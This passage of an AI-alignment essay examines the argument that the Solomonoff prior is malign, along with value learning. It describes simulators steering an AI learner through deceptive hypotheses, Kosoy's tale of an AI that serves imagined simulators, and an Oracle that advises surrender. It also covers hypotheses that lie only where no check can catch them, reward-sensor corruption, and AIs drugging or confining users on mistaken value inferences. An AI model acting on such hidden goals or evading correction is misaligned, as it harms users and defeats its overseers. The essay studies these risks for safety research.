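These objections are convincing against agents who rely on exact simulation. They are weaker against agents who guess, since a job applicant can prepare for an interview without simulating the employer's brain. Nostalgebraist accepts that approximate knowledge might be enough, but complains that presentations of the argument never explain how the agents would get it. The complaint is fair, since Xu describes agents simulating learners and deciding what to tell them but says little about what such agents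 could compute.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) explains why Cole Wyeth stopped rejecting the argument. He had rejected it on different grounds, thinking that the Solomonoff prior is a correct way to reason, so if it gives weight to simulations, people should too, and nobody is under attack. He changed his mind because the prior makes a mistake that people do not make. People know that anything that makes predictions about the universe is part of the universe, and probably runs on something like a brain or a computer. The prior lacks this assumption. Under the prior, it is a strange coincidence for the predictor to be inside a robot, much as it would be for it to be inside a star, and the hypothesis of an interested simulator explains the coincidence away. Wyeth compares this to a person who concludes that a god must have made the universe because they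 were so unlikely to be a thinking being instead of a rock.

He kept most of his other doubts. The agents' universe has to be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, because a very late moment may take many bits to specify. The agents must have enormous computing power and care a great deal about universes they can never visit. They may also have to coordinate with rivals who are trying the same thing. The learner must be able to reason about such agents, or they cannot influence it.

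Wyeth also thinks the saving in bits is small. On this view, any program that simulates a universe full of intelligent life already contains most of a definition of intelligence, so "the intelligent thing on that planet" is a fairly short address. This contradicts Kosoy's suggestion of a hundred bits, though neither derives a figure. Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

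Rival civilisations might also cancel out each other's influence. If many of them want to push a decision in different directions, none gains much, and they may foresee this and not try. Xu gives two replies. First, weight falls so steeply with a hypothesis's length that the simplest civilisation with an interest in a decision may have most of the influence over it. Second, if a hundred civilisations are equally simple, each could act with a probability of 1%, so that they rarely conflict and each gets a hundredth of the gains on average. The second reply requires them to cooperate without ever communicating, which is a strong assumption.

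Premise 3 is therefore plausible at best. No one has calculated the quantities it depends on, and reasonable guesses about them differ enough to reverse the result. Nobody has supplied an upper limit on the weight of malign hypotheses either, and the kind of proof Kosoy wants would need one.

### Whether other priors have the same problem

No real system runs the Solomonoff prior, so Xu accepts that the argument might have no relevance to the real world. Kosoy disagreed in her review of his post, arguing that the problem is general and not peculiar to this prior. In her view, the attack needs only three things: the AI must prefer simple explanations, its hypotheses must be about its own observations and actions (a condition she calls cartesianism), and it must be able to reason about what kinds of civilisation exist in simple universes and what they want (a subject she calls metacosmology).

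Her illustration is a fairy tale in which seven wizards summon a highly intelligent being, called the Holy One, to save their world. Their spell gives it a strong desire to help whoever summoned it. It soon understands their world far better than they do, but it keeps wondering why it is the Holy One and not a milkmaid or some water in the sea. Metacosmology explains this where the laws of nature do not, because civilisations in many simple universes would have reason to simulate precisely the Holy One's point of view. The Holy One decides that the simulators are its real summoners and sets out to serve them. It only estimates what simulators in general are likely to want, and never runs the Solomonoff prior or simulates another universe in detail.

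One reader replied that people do not reason like this, and that no argument about other universes could motivate him to stab his family. Kosoy answered that people already do counterintuitive things to each other for their own good, such as surgery and vaccination, and that some do so because they believe gods would send them to heaven or hell. The reader found it hard to imagine being more than 95% confident in any such argument. He asked Kosoy whether she would end up believing in the simulators if she studied metacosmology herself and, if not, why an intelligent AI would.

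Kosoy attributed his doubt to not knowing metacosmology, and asked him to imagine that it explained the exact values of physical constants that nothing else could explain. She answered his question by saying that the conclusion depends on who is asking. The simulation hypothesis is convincing to the Holy One, whom simulators would want to influence, but much less convincing to a milkmaid, whom nobody has any reason to simulate. This also answers Cohen and Hutter, who argue that if the hypothesis with agents were simpler, people should believe it about their own world. In the AXRP interview, Kosoy describes this as a breakdown of agreement, in which an AI and its user see the same evidence from different positions and reach different conclusions. Her argument in the review is informal, and she leaves the mathematics for later. It shows how an AI could come to believe the simulation hypothesis,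 but not how likely that is.

Dávid Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, makes the argument without relying on short programs. He imagines that humanity builds an Oracle, an AI that honestly predicts the observable results of decisions. During a territorial dispute with an alien civilisation, people ask it how likely their president is to approve of the outcome in ten years if they fight, and if they give in. By any normal calculation, the humans would win the war and be glad of it. But the Oracle reasons that simulating an Oracle at such a moment takes little compute and that there may be millions of simulations for every real case, so it concludes that it is probably in a simulation.

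It then estimates that the aliens' values are more common in the universe than human values. It concludes that whoever runs such simulations probably shares the aliens' values, and will show it an approving president only if humanity gives in. So the Oracle predicts that giving in will lead to approval, and humanity loses the territory. This can happen without any actual simulator doing anything in the real world.

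In Matolcsi's version the simulations outweigh the alternatives because there are many of them, whereas in Xu's a single simulation can do so because its location takes few bits to describe. Matolcsi regards this as the only important difference. The Solomonoff prior is one way of weighing possible observers when the universe is infinite and simple counting fails. Matolcsi's version is easier to follow and requires less of the agents, but it depends on the assumption that many civilisations would run such simulations, for which there is no evidence.

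Matolcsi thinks the main mistake was asking for probabilities. A decision may affect whole galaxies in the real world but very little in a simulation that takes little compute. If the Oracle weighted each possibility by how much depended on it, the real world would get most of the weight even if it were improbable. This might work for an AI that already knows what matters. A value learner doesn't know yet, and the malign hypotheses include their own account of what matters, so the weighting would depend on the inference they distort. He expects none of this to matter in practice for some time, because a truthful Oracle is hard to build and dangerous to rely on for more ordinary reasons.

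### Priors meant to exclude simulations

If the agents' universe gains weight because running time is free, an obvious remedy is to charge for it. A speed prior does this by giving a program that runs for t steps a weight proportional to

2^(−|p|) / t.

Each doubling of the running time then reduces a hypothesis's weight as much as one extra bit does. In the invented example above, the malign account would lose its 140-bit advantage if it took more than about 10^42 times as long to run as the true one. It would certainly take longer, since the agents have to evolve, understand their physics and simulate other universes before they can predict anything.

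But the true account is also extremely slow, because it simulates our universe from the beginning. A reader of Wyeth's post pointed out that a limit on running time usually excludes our own universe too. The remaining programs are fast shortcuts that happen to predict well. They may not describe the world in any way that people would recognise, and one of them could be a learning procedure with goals of its own. Xu reports a related argument by Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher. A fast program may search for another program and then run it, and ensuring that this second program is also fast would take extra time. A prior that penalises slowness can therefore still favour a program that contains a slow one.

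Kosoy likewise thinks the attack can survive a speed prior. The Holy One needed only general estimates about simulators, and a fast program could contain those. A designer could try to make the AI unable to form these estimates, but Kosoy considers this very dangerous because the protection would disappear as the AI became more capable.

Xu also considers hiding the prior from the agents. Designers could choose the programming language based on precise details of recent history, so that agents elsewhere could not predict which version of the prior the learner would use. The agents would then lose the 20 to 30 bits they gained by concentrating on languages that suit them. This works only if the agents find it hard to simulate history that precisely, and if civilisations favoured by different languages do not cooperate.

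In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy suggests using metacosmology against the simulators. If researchers understood which civilisations would run simulations and why, they might be able to construct an "atheist prior" that excludes simulation hypotheses. She warns that this might be very difficult. The research would also be risky, because people who knew what potential simulators wanted could become targets for blackmail. She says they would have to commit in advance to refusing it.

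A designer would also need a formal test for whether a program contains a simulation. A simulation can produce the same data as the real world, so the test would have to examine the program's inner workings. If the test were too narrow, agents could look for a form of simulation it missed, and an AI that knew more metacosmology than its designers might give weight to simulators they had not considered. A test that was too broad would exclude true hypotheses, because developers do test AI systems in simulated environments. An atheist prior would also not address the reversed and twisted reward functions that no agent designed.

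Neither speed priors nor atheist priors remove what Kosoy considers the root of the problem, which is that the AI treats its own position in the world as a fact that needs explaining. She concludes in her review that a robust defence probably has to get rid of cartesianism, and infra-Bayesian physicalism is her attempt to do so.

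## Why data penalises false predictions but not false values

A malign hypothesis with a large starting weight would do little harm if evidence soon reduced that weight, as it usually does for false hypotheses. Kosoy's fourth premise is that no evidence can do this to a hypothesis that is wrong only about what the person values. A short calculation shows why.

### Worlds and values

Write each hypothesis as a pair (w, v). The world w covers everything that happens, including whatever the AI's sensors record, and v is what the person in that world values. The likelihood of data D is then

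P(D | w, v) = P(D | w),

because w already gives a probability to every word and button press, and v cannot change it. People's values still affect what they do. If a woman orders soup because she likes it, the events in her brain that led to the order belong to w. The statement that those events amount to liking soup is v.

To compare two hypotheses, divide one posterior by the other. The sum in Bayes' rule is the same for both and cancels, which leaves

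P(w₁, v₁ | D) / P(w₂, v₂ | D) = [P(w₁, v₁) / P(w₂, v₂)] × [P(D | w₁) / P(D | w₂)].

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. If the two hypotheses share a world and differ only in v, the likelihood ratio is 1 whatever the data are, so even a billion observations leave the odds unchanged. The ratio is also 1 for two different worlds that give the same probability to everything the AI could observe, such as a real city and a perfect simulation of it.

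Experiments don't change this. When the AI acts and records the results, the likelihood is the product of each observation's probability given what the AI had already seen and done. Two hypotheses that agree about the result of every possible experiment therefore have the same likelihood.

The same algebra shows how value learning can ever succeed. The probability that the person has values v is

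P(v | D) = Σ P(w | D) × P(v | w),

where the sum runs over worlds. Data change the first factor, because they tell the AI which world it is probably in. The second factor is how likely the person is to have values v if the world is w. It comes from the prior, and no observation alters it. Ten orders of soup told the meal-planning AI something about a woman's tastes only because its prior already connected ordering soup with liking soup. Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions do their work in this factor too.

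Eliezer Yudkowsky's *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* makes a similar point with a dialogue about an investment company. Every investor who withdrew their money after two years has received 144% of what they put in. The company's spokesman claims that observation supports the founder's honesty and that any suspicion is mere theory. But a fraudster who paid old investors with new investors' money would have made the same payments. The founder's honesty can't be observed directly, so any conclusion about it from the payments requires a theory. The sceptic decides between honesty and fraud by asking what sorts of people and companies tend to exist.

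That is a sensible way to judge an investment, partly because other frauds have collapsed and investigators have examined their accounts. The AI has no comparable record for v. It has only what people do and say, and the rival hypotheses all predict the same words and actions.

### What a false forecast costs

Forecasts are different because a theorem limits how much a bad prior can harm them. If a forecaster gives probability q to something that then happens, their log loss is log₂(1/q) bits. The loss is 0 bits if they were certain, 1 if they said 50%, and 10 if they said 1 in 1,024.

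A Bayesian learner averages the forecasts of all its hypotheses according to their weights. The probability that this mixture gives to the whole run of data is

M(D) = Σ P(h) × P(D | h) ≥ P(h\*) × P(D | h\*),

where h\* is the true hypothesis. The inequality holds because h\* is one of the terms in the sum and no term is negative. Taking logarithms gives

log₂(1/M(D)) − log₂(1/P(D | h\*)) ≤ log₂(1/P(h\*)).

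The left side is the learner's total loss minus the loss of someone who knew the truth from the beginning. This difference never exceeds the right side, however long the learner runs. If the true hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/1,024, the limit is 10 bits. The learner could then assign 50% to at most ten events to which the true hypothesis assigned 100%.

The proof uses nothing about the true hypothesis except its prior weight. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* defines Solomonoff's method directly in terms of such weights instead of the lengths of shortest programs. The bound also holds on a finite computer. A reader of *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* pointed out that a learner that considers only programs below some length and running time will do nearly as well as the best predictor among them.

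This is why theorists often worry little about the choice of prior. The Solomonoff prior depends on the programming language, and a common answer to this objection is that different versions of the prior converge as data accumulate. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that this answer is in tension with another common one, that computers can approximate the prior. Even where the versions converge, they do so only in their predictions, so two learners that use different languages could come to agree about everything a woman will do and still disagree about what she wants.

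Wentworth used guarantees of this kind to argue that malign agents gain less than Xu had claimed, in a review posted under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Xu had argued that such agents could accept bad predictions in worlds they don't care about to predict well in the worlds they want to influence. Wentworth replied that this gains them nothing in the long run, because in any world that a program could generate, no program keeps outpredicting the Solomonoff prior. This supports his point to Kosoy that malign agents have limited influence and lose some of it with every distorted forecast.

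A hypothesis that loses probability by making false predictions is unlikely to regain much of it. When the data come from the true hypothesis, the likelihood ratio of any rival to the truth averages at most 1, so the chance that the data ever favour the rival by 10 bits, a factor of 1,024, is at most 1 in 1,024.

Wentworth concluded that the malign agents must lose if the learner sees enough data before anyone asks it for an answer. He admitted that nobody could say how much is enough, because the guarantee involves a constant that no computer can calculate. He also noted that the guarantee covers only worlds that a program could generate. The ideal Solomonoff learner is not a program, so the guarantee doesn't cover a world that contains the learner or reacts to its forecasts. A forecast of a bank run, for example, may cause one. Wentworth thought that malign agents matter only in such cases,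 and he expected the problem to disappear once theorists could handle learners that are part of the world they predict.

### Lies that are worth their cost

The bound limits the total size of a learner's errors in bits, regardless of what depends on each error. Kosoy's reply to Wentworth relies on this gap. Suppose a malign hypothesis starts 20 bits ahead of the truth and forecasts perfectly for years. Then it predicts that a change to the AI's own code will be harmless, and assigns a probability of only 1 in 1,024 to what actually happens. The AI makes the change, which replaces its goals with those of the malign agents. The hypothesis loses 10 bits for the false forecast, which the bound counts as no worse than ten vague forecasts about the weather, but the AI's goals have already been replaced by the time it could learn from the error.

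In a comment replying to Wentworth's review, Christiano said he thought malign behaviour requires important decisions on which the learner can get no feedback, and agents that can recognise those decisions. The agents can then be honest everywhere else and lie only where nobody will find out. He accepted that the problem would be unimportant if the learner got feedback on every important decision and had time to recover from its mistakes, but he did not see how a better treatment of learners that are part of the world they are learning about would remove it. He also agreed with Wentworth that malign agents are unlikely to matter much in realistic cases, because designers have other reasons to avoid a learner that is far weaker than the agents in its hypotheses.

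Wentworth preferred this account to his own, although he thought catastrophes were less central to it than Christiano did. In his view, the purpose of feedback is to supply information. To train away the influence of malign agents, people must be able to identify the right decision in every class of cases that an agent could recognise. If they can't do this for some class, they can't produce the training data for it, even if every mistake is reversible. Questions about what a person really values seem to be such a class, and a malign agent would easily recognise them.

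Two readers of Wyeth's post had a similar dispute. One relied on the error bound to trust a learner restricted to short, fast programs. The other thought that such bounds could not exclude a program with goals of its own, since it can wait as long as it likes before making a false prediction. The first reader was right that the bound holds at every moment, not just in the distant future. But an agent can still choose when to make the false predictions that the bound allows.

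A malign hypothesis that doesn't fix the moment of its false prediction in advance can lose weight before that moment comes. Suppose it gives a 10% chance of interference at each important moment. Every such moment that passes without interference lowers its weight by log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits, so a lead of 10 bits is gone after 66 of them. Wei Dai suggested that the simulators could keep up their share of the weight by copying a world where nothing had happened yet and starting new simulations from there. But the prior had to give those later simulations their weight from the start, and part of that total is lost with each moment that passes without interference. Wyeth accepts that a learner would eventually conclude that it is not in a simulation of this type, though he thinks the fear of interference could influence it for many years. A hypothesis that only misstates someone's values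 loses no weight as time passes, because it never predicts anything unusual.

The reader who offered the $400 pointed out that an agent can also make false predictions without being penalised, if they are about actions the learner is unlikely to choose. For example, a malign hypothesis might imply that the AI will start a fire if it ever consults its engineers. An AI that believes this never consults them, so it never discovers that there would have been no fire. False claims about observables can therefore escape penalty, as false claims about values do, when nobody checks them. But designers can test the claim about the fire by ordering the AI to consult the engineers, whereas no order they could give would make a person's values appear in the data.

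### The woman who nurses her father

Kosoy's example is a "Truman show" interpretation of the user. In the film *The Truman Show*, a man doesn't know that his town is the set of a television show and everyone he meets is an actor. In her version, the AI is in his position and the user is one of the actors.

A woman gives up her job to nurse her dying father. She feeds him, sits up with him at night, argues with his doctors and weeps at his funeral. An AI that has observed her for years concludes that she loved him. According to a malign hypothesis, she is an alien that wants only for the universe to contain as many glass beads as possible. She plays a loving daughter because she lives in a simulation whose owners delete any performer who stops playing her part.

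The AI could try to find out which account is true. If it asks her whether she loved her father, both hypotheses predict that she will say yes and be hurt by the question. If it offers her a warehouse full of beads, both predict that she will be bewildered. Suppose it then acts on the malign hypothesis and starts to melt down the hospital's windows. Both hypotheses predict that she will beg it to stop. Under the malign one, she begs because a loving daughter would, and she dare not stop pretending to be one. Her protest therefore doesn't change the odds between the two hypotheses, though it would persuade any human observer.

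Suppose only these two hypotheses remain, weighted as in the Solomonoff prior, where each extra bit of program length halves the weight. The malign one might be 10 bits shorter than the true one, perhaps because its agents write their data where a short program can find them. It would then start with odds of 1,024 to 1 in its favour, a probability of 99.9%. A single false prediction could make the odds even, if the malign hypothesis gave a probability of 1 in 1,024 to an event that the true one treated as certain, and the event happened. But the false claim that she wants beads does not lower the malign hypothesis's probability, which is still 99.9% after her father's funeral and another fifty years of watching her.

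If the malign hypothesis is 20 bits longer than the true one, it starts at about one in a million and stays there.

| What happens | Malign hypothesis 10 bits shorter | Malign hypothesis 20 bits longer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 99.9% | 1 in a million |
| Fifty years of correct forecasts, with a false account of her values | 99.9% | 1 in a million |
| One false forecast that costs 10 bits | 50% | 1 in a billion |

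Both columns could describe the same pair of hypotheses written in different programming languages. Two AIs, one using each language, would then predict her tears equally well, but one of them would be almost certain that she was acting.

A real learner considers more than two hypotheses, so the probability of a malign one can rise when others make false predictions, as in the lunch example, even though its odds relative to the true hypothesis stay the same. There may also be many malign hypotheses, such as that the woman secretly wants glass cubes or copper wire. A thousand of them, each with a probability of one in a million, have a total probability of about 0.1%. Safety depends on this total, so ruling out any particular one achieves little.

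A false account avoids any penalty only if its predictions exactly match those of the true one. Suppose the simulators copied the woman slightly wrong, and their hypothesis loses an average of a millionth of a bit per observation. If the AI receives a million observations a day, the hypothesis will lose a 10-bit lead in ten days. Data are therefore very effective against inaccurate simulations, and a simulation that has to reproduce a human life from the atoms up could easily be inaccurate.

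This objection is serious if the AI runs each hypothesis as a program, but weaker if the AI only reasons about the hypotheses, as Kosoy expects. An AI that cannot calculate the woman's behaviour exactly in either world has to estimate it. It may well conclude that competent simulators would copy the real world faithfully, and then use the same estimate for both hypotheses. The forecasts would then match even if an actual simulator would have copied the real world badly.

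### What the prior can still do

Kosoy wrote that malign hypotheses can attack the step from observables to values "with impunity". She was right that the data cannot penalise them for this, but the prior can, and any penalty it imposes is permanent. A malign hypothesis that starts 20 bits behind the true one cannot catch up by predicting well, because the true one predicts at least as well. If designers could find a prior that put all the malign hypotheses together far enough behind, those hypotheses would stay behind however much data came in.

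There is some reason to expect such a penalty. To predict the woman's behaviour, the malign hypothesis must contain everything about a loving daughter that the true one contains, plus the beads and the owners of the simulation. Other things being equal, this makes it longer, much as Kokotajlo argued about degenerate explanations of behaviour. It can only be shorter if it saves bits elsewhere, for instance in specifying where to read the data. The dispute about premise 3 is over the size of that saving.

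A better theory of minds could penalise some false values, but not all of them. Some philosophers hold that the physical facts about a brain settle what its owner values. A designer who agreed could give each world w a single v that fits it, and zero probability to the rest. This would exclude a hypothesis that describes the real woman's brain correctly but assigns her a desire for beads. It would not exclude the Truman show interpretation, because in that world an alien mind really is behind the performance, and the alien's values fit that world. Since that world differs from the real one in a part that the AI cannot observe, the designer would have to penalise the world itself.

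Designers also lose their usual way of detecting a bad prior. In forecasting, a prior that puts the truth 20 bits behind adds at most about 20 bits of loss, and designers can watch the forecasts improve. With values, the same mistake is permanent and no test of forecasts can detect it. The mixture M(D) depends on each world's total weight, so it stays the same however that weight is divided among values. It also stays the same if weight moves between two worlds that give the same forecasts. An AI that is 99.9% sure the woman loved her father and an AI that is 99.9% sure she was acting would score the same on every test of predicting her behaviour. A good record of prediction is therefore evidence that an AI has the right view of someone's values only if there is a separate argument for its prior.

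### How a small weight can do harm

Suppose the designers do fairly well, and the malign hypothesis has a fixed probability of one in a million. Whether this is safe depends on how the AI turns probabilities into actions.

| How the AI decides | Malign hypothesis at 99.9% | Malign hypothesis at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| It acts on the most probable hypothesis | Makes beads | Helps the woman |
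| It averages over hypotheses, and each scores outcomes from 0 to 1 | Usually makes beads | Helps the woman unless her options are almost equally good |
| It averages, with no limit on the scores | Usually makes beads | Makes beads if the malign hypothesis puts enough at stake |
| It picks a hypothesis at random, by weight, for each decision | Makes beads 999 times in 1,000 | Makes beads about once in a million decisions |

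An AI that acts on its best guess ignores a malign hypothesis until that hypothesis becomes the best guess. This is safe when the malign hypothesis has a probability of one in a million and disastrous when it has a probability of 99.9%, and the AI's behaviour gives no warning before the switch.

Averaging is more gradual. Let ε be the weight of the malign hypothesis, and suppose that every score lies between 0 and 1. At worst, the malign hypothesis scores the harmful option 1 and the good option 0. The AI then chooses the harmful option only if the woman's loss from it, on the same scale, is smaller than

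ε / (1 − ε),

which for one in a million is about a millionth. If the AI chooses a plan for the whole future at once, this also limits the total harm. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example the AI drugged a man because the loss by his real values was only 0.001 and the twisted hypothesis had a weight of 1%, which was more than enough.

A millionth may still be a lot. On a scale where 0 means that everyone on Earth dies and 1 means that everyone lives, a millionth is about 8,000 lives. But it is still a limit, and a designer could lower it by improving the prior. Ten more bits of penalty would reduce it to about eight lives.

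Without a limit on the scores, no fixed penalty is enough. The malign hypothesis might imply that making beads matters a billion times as much as anything the true hypothesis describes. At a weight of one in a million, it would still count a thousand times as much as the woman's real interests. Another hypothesis could replace the billion with 10^100. Writing down the larger number takes only a few more bits, so the weight falls by a factor of perhaps ten or a hundred while the stakes rise by a factor of 10^91. Some further hypothesis always gains more in stakes than it loses in weight, so the average never converges.

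One commenter under Wyeth's post imagined this happening to an agent in its daily life. The agent considers that an evil demon may be simulating it and will impose an unimaginably large loss unless its next action is the one the demon wants. The commenter hoped that a better decision theory would help. Simulators have a reason to threaten only agents that would give in, so an agent that reliably refuses may never face the threat. Another reader objected that an agent has to use its beliefs to work out what situation it is in, and the malign hypothesis is among those beliefs. The agent's model of the world would begin to predict that most of the available actions end in disaster, and this would not look like an attack to the agent.

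Limiting the scores is thus a valuable precaution, but the designers cannot learn from the data how to do it. In the standard picture of a rational agent, multiplying all of someone's values by a thousand does not change which option they prefer, so the size of a score is as unobservable as the rest of v. If the designers fit every hypothesis onto a scale from 0 to 1, they are deciding that no person's interests, real or imagined, may count for more than a fixed amount. This stops the malign agents from choosing the scale, but it may also undervalue a person whose stakes really are unusually high.

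Choosing a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its weight, is a reasonable method in ordinary learning because it makes the AI try hypotheses it is unsure of. False ones make bad predictions, so they lose weight and are chosen less and less often. A false hypothesis about values never loses weight in this way. If its chance of being chosen is one in a million at each decision, the chance that the AI acts on it at least once in a million decisions is about 63%, and a single irreversible action may be enough to cause lasting harm.

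An AI could instead let the stakes count against the simulators, as Matolcsi would have his Oracle do. Christiano made a related suggestion in the thread under Xu's post. An AI could judge its options by their consequences for whatever is valuable, across all the worlds it considers possible, without first asking which world best explains its own experiences. Even if malign hypotheses dominate the explanation of those experiences, they don't necessarily account for most of what is valuable.

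Christiano saw that this depends on where the AI gets its idea of value. If the AI has to learn what is valuable by observing a human, its idea of value again depends on an explanation of its experiences, and he thought it would be open to the same attack.

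## Whether questions, brain data or shared concepts can close the gap

An AI that learns someone's values from their behaviour could also ask them what they want, scan their brain, or use concepts it already shares with them. These methods would correct many ordinary mistakes. If the meal-planning AI suspects that the woman orders soup only to fit in with her colleagues, it can ask her, and she will probably tell it. Questions can expose an ordinary false hypothesis because it predicts the wrong answer to some of them, but a malign hypothesis can predict every answer correctly and still give a false reason for it.

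### Asking the user

To infer the woman's values from her answer, the AI also has to know whether she answered honestly and freely, and whether the microphone recorded her correctly. Anything that makes her answer an inaccurate report of her values, such as a threat, a drug or a faulty sensor, is corruption in Kosoy's sense. The AI's own actions can cause this corruption.

Corrupted answers matter less to an AI that only predicts what a person will say. If someone has bribed her to say yes, the right prediction is yes, and the AI can check it when she answers. An AI that tries to learn her values may find evidence of the bribe in her bank records, but it still needs an assumption about how bribed people's answers relate to their values, and asking her more questions can't supply that assumption.

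A malign hypothesis can imply that the woman's honest answers are corrupt, because the simulation's owners force her to give them. It can also imply that corrupt answers are honest. Suppose it implies that a certain drug frees her from fear of the simulation's owners. An AI that believed this might drug her for her own good. If the drug actually made her agree with anything, she would agree that she wanted glass beads, and the AI would take this as her first honest answer. The true hypothesis also predicts that she would agree, so her answer would not favour either hypothesis.

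Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied corruption mathematically, without any malign agents. In their model, each state of the world has a true reward, which measures how good the state really is, and an observed reward, which is what the AI receives. A corruption function C connects them:

R_observed(s) = C(s, R_true(s)).

In most states, C may leave the reward unchanged. But in one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so C turns every true reward there into the maximum, 1.

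If the corruption function C could be anything, the AI cannot learn the true reward. Every possible world has a mirror world in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r, and C changes it back before the AI sees it. The AI receives the same data in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. Over 100 steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 100, so if it earns 90 in one, it earns 10 in the other. This proves the regret theorem that Armstrong and Mindermann applied to planners. The mirror world works like their reversed pair.

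Everitt and colleagues did not find this surprising, since unrestricted corruption removes any connection between what the AI observes and what is true. They then generously assumed that designers had made certain states safe from corruption, such as those in which the robot is back in the lab, and that only a limited number of the other states were corrupt. They also assumed that the robot could never get stuck, that it could stay in any state, and that good states were common.

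Even then, with 100 risky states, two of them corrupt, a Bayesian AI can end up losing 0.99 of a possible 1 point at every step. This can happen whether the AI tries to maximise the observed reward or tries to maximise the true reward and treats the observed reward only as evidence. Even the second kind of AI cannot find out which states are corrupt, so it settles in the state that seems best, which may be a corrupt one.

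The robot gets evidence about each state only from that state, so it has to learn how good the shower is from a sensor that fails there. If it could also ask someone in the kitchen about the shower, it could compare the reports. Everitt and colleagues prove that an AI can learn the true reward if it can get a report on every state either from a safe state or from more than 2q states, where q is the largest number of states that may be corrupt. If three may be corrupt, seven reports are enough, because at least four must be accurate and the majority will therefore be right.

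Stories could plausibly meet this condition, because a robot can hear them almost anywhere and they can describe almost any situation. So could people's careful evaluations of situations, made while the robot is in the lab. Watching someone act is less reliable, because their actions mostly reveal how they compare the few states they can soon reach. In one example, an AI and a person move between two places. In the second place, the AI always sees the person try to stay, but half the time she ends up leaving. She may want to stay and often fail, or she may be trying to leave while something about the place makes the AI misperceive her actions. Both explanations predict the same data, so an AI that thinks corruption is less likely than its absence concludes that she wants to stay, and keeps her there.

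If an AI cannot get enough reports, it could optimise less hard. Everitt and colleagues analyse quantilisation, in which the AI chooses at random among the states whose observed reward is above some threshold. Under their generous assumptions, if at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, the AI loses at most about 6% of the possible reward on average. An adversary can also no longer do much damage by corrupting only the state that looks best.

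All of these remedies require corruption to be limited. According to the Truman show interpretation, the lab, the kitchen and every story are part of the simulation, so there is no safe state and no honest majority. Everitt and colleagues accept that an AI cannot tell a world without corruption from a world in which every state is corrupt in a consistent way. Designers who rely on a majority vote have therefore given the second kind of world no weight in the prior. That may be a good decision, but the AI's observations cannot confirm it.

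It would also be hard to write the assumption so that it excludes the right hypotheses. Everitt and colleagues intend it for faulty sensors, and think irrational people and mistaken evaluations probably call for different assumptions. If the woman is an actress, the lab's sensors may work perfectly, recording exactly what she says even though it is false.

### Looking inside the person

In the discussion under *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth argued that whether a model of a person is right depends on the person's internal structure as well as their behaviour. Two chess programs might make the same move in every position, one by searching ahead and the other by looking up the answer in a table. Only someone who read the code could tell them apart. Similarly, a model in which a man compares drinks and picks the one he likes is wrong if nothing in his head compares drinks.

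Brain data could rule out some of the explanations that behaviour leaves open. A scan might show that the man's brain weighs tea against coffee before he chooses, and that the result changes when he is thirsty. This would count against the hypothesis of the indifferent tea drinker, whose values make no difference to his choices. Brain data would also help the AI recognise mistakes. If the man leaves his umbrella on the train and his brain shows no sign that he planned to, the AI has some reason to think he forgot it.

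The perverse tea drinker is harder to rule out. Suppose a signal in the man's brain is stronger for tea than for coffee, and he always chooses the drink with the stronger signal. From the same scan, one observer could call the signal liking and conclude that he chooses what he likes most, while another could call it dislike and conclude that he chooses what he dislikes most. Almost everyone would prefer the first description, but that preference relies on a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Brain data leave fewer cases for such assumptions to settle, but do not make them unnecessary.

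A brain scan is also observable data, so a simulation hypothesis can account for it. The simulators could send the AI's scanner exactly the images that a loving daughter's brain would produce. This is much harder than imitating what she says. If the scan were detailed, even small errors in the simulators' copy of her brain could quickly count against the hypothesis, but an accurate copy would avoid this penalty.

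Such a copy creates a different problem for the malign hypothesis. If the simulation contains every working part of her brain, then on many views of the mind it contains a woman who loved her father. The copied brain explains everything she says and does without an alien imitating her. Under the malign hypothesis, the alien would still be the user, even though it has no effect on the user's behaviour. Designers might be able to exclude this by defining the user as whatever produces the behaviour, as Kosoy's later proposal does by identifying the user as a program.

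Brain data help more than another questionnaire would, because the simulators must either risk an inaccurate copy or include something very like the real woman. Even so, the AI might not serve her, because it could still believe that its real user is one of the simulators, who has never been in the scanner.

### Relying on shared concepts

Wentworth hoped that an AI would already have a concept of human values, so it would not have to find a person's values among billions of brain readings. His argument in *Alignment By Default* starts with the example of trees. A simulation of every molecule in a forest would not mark where one tree ends and the next begins. Yet neural networks trained only to predict their data often have a simple internal representation of trees, such as a single neuron or a pattern of activity across a few neurons.

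He explains this with the idea of a natural abstraction, a summary of everything about an object that matters far away from it. The presence of a tree matters to someone on the other side of a field, but the exact position of each of its molecules doesn't, because the random motion of the air wipes that information out. A system with limited memory would keep the summary and discard the rest, and many different systems would end up with much the same summary.

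Evolution assembled trees from whatever happened to work, and "tree" is a useful concept. It assembled people's values in the same way, so they could also form a useful concept, even if they seem untidy. Wentworth thinks that "human" is a natural abstraction, as "tree" is, and that humans have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict, including neural networks, would develop a simple internal representation of human values.

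The AI then has to use that representation, and Wentworth was less hopeful that it would. People can train it only on data about what they want, such as ratings of its behaviour, which at best approximate their values. The AI could fit the ratings by using its concept of human values, or by modelling how people produce ratings, including what they overlook. Wentworth hoped that the ratings would be good enough to lead the AI to use its concept of values but too noisy for it to learn how people produced them. He admitted that such data might not exist.

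He gave the second step a 10–20% chance of success if the concept is there. Multiplying the two estimates gives 7–14%, in line with his overall figure of about 10%. He put the chance of long-term success at perhaps half that, because the first aligned AI would have to help align its successors, and nobody could be sure that it was aligned. He thought the most likely failure was an AI that had learned to look as if it was doing what people wanted. These figures are one researcher's judgement from 2020, and he did not claim great confidence in them.

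Wentworth later clarified that he had meant the inputs to human values, the things that people's values are about. This claim is more plausible, but it would help less with inferring values. An AI could share the woman's concepts of her father, pain and death without knowing how much she wanted him to live, so it would still have to infer her values from what she does.

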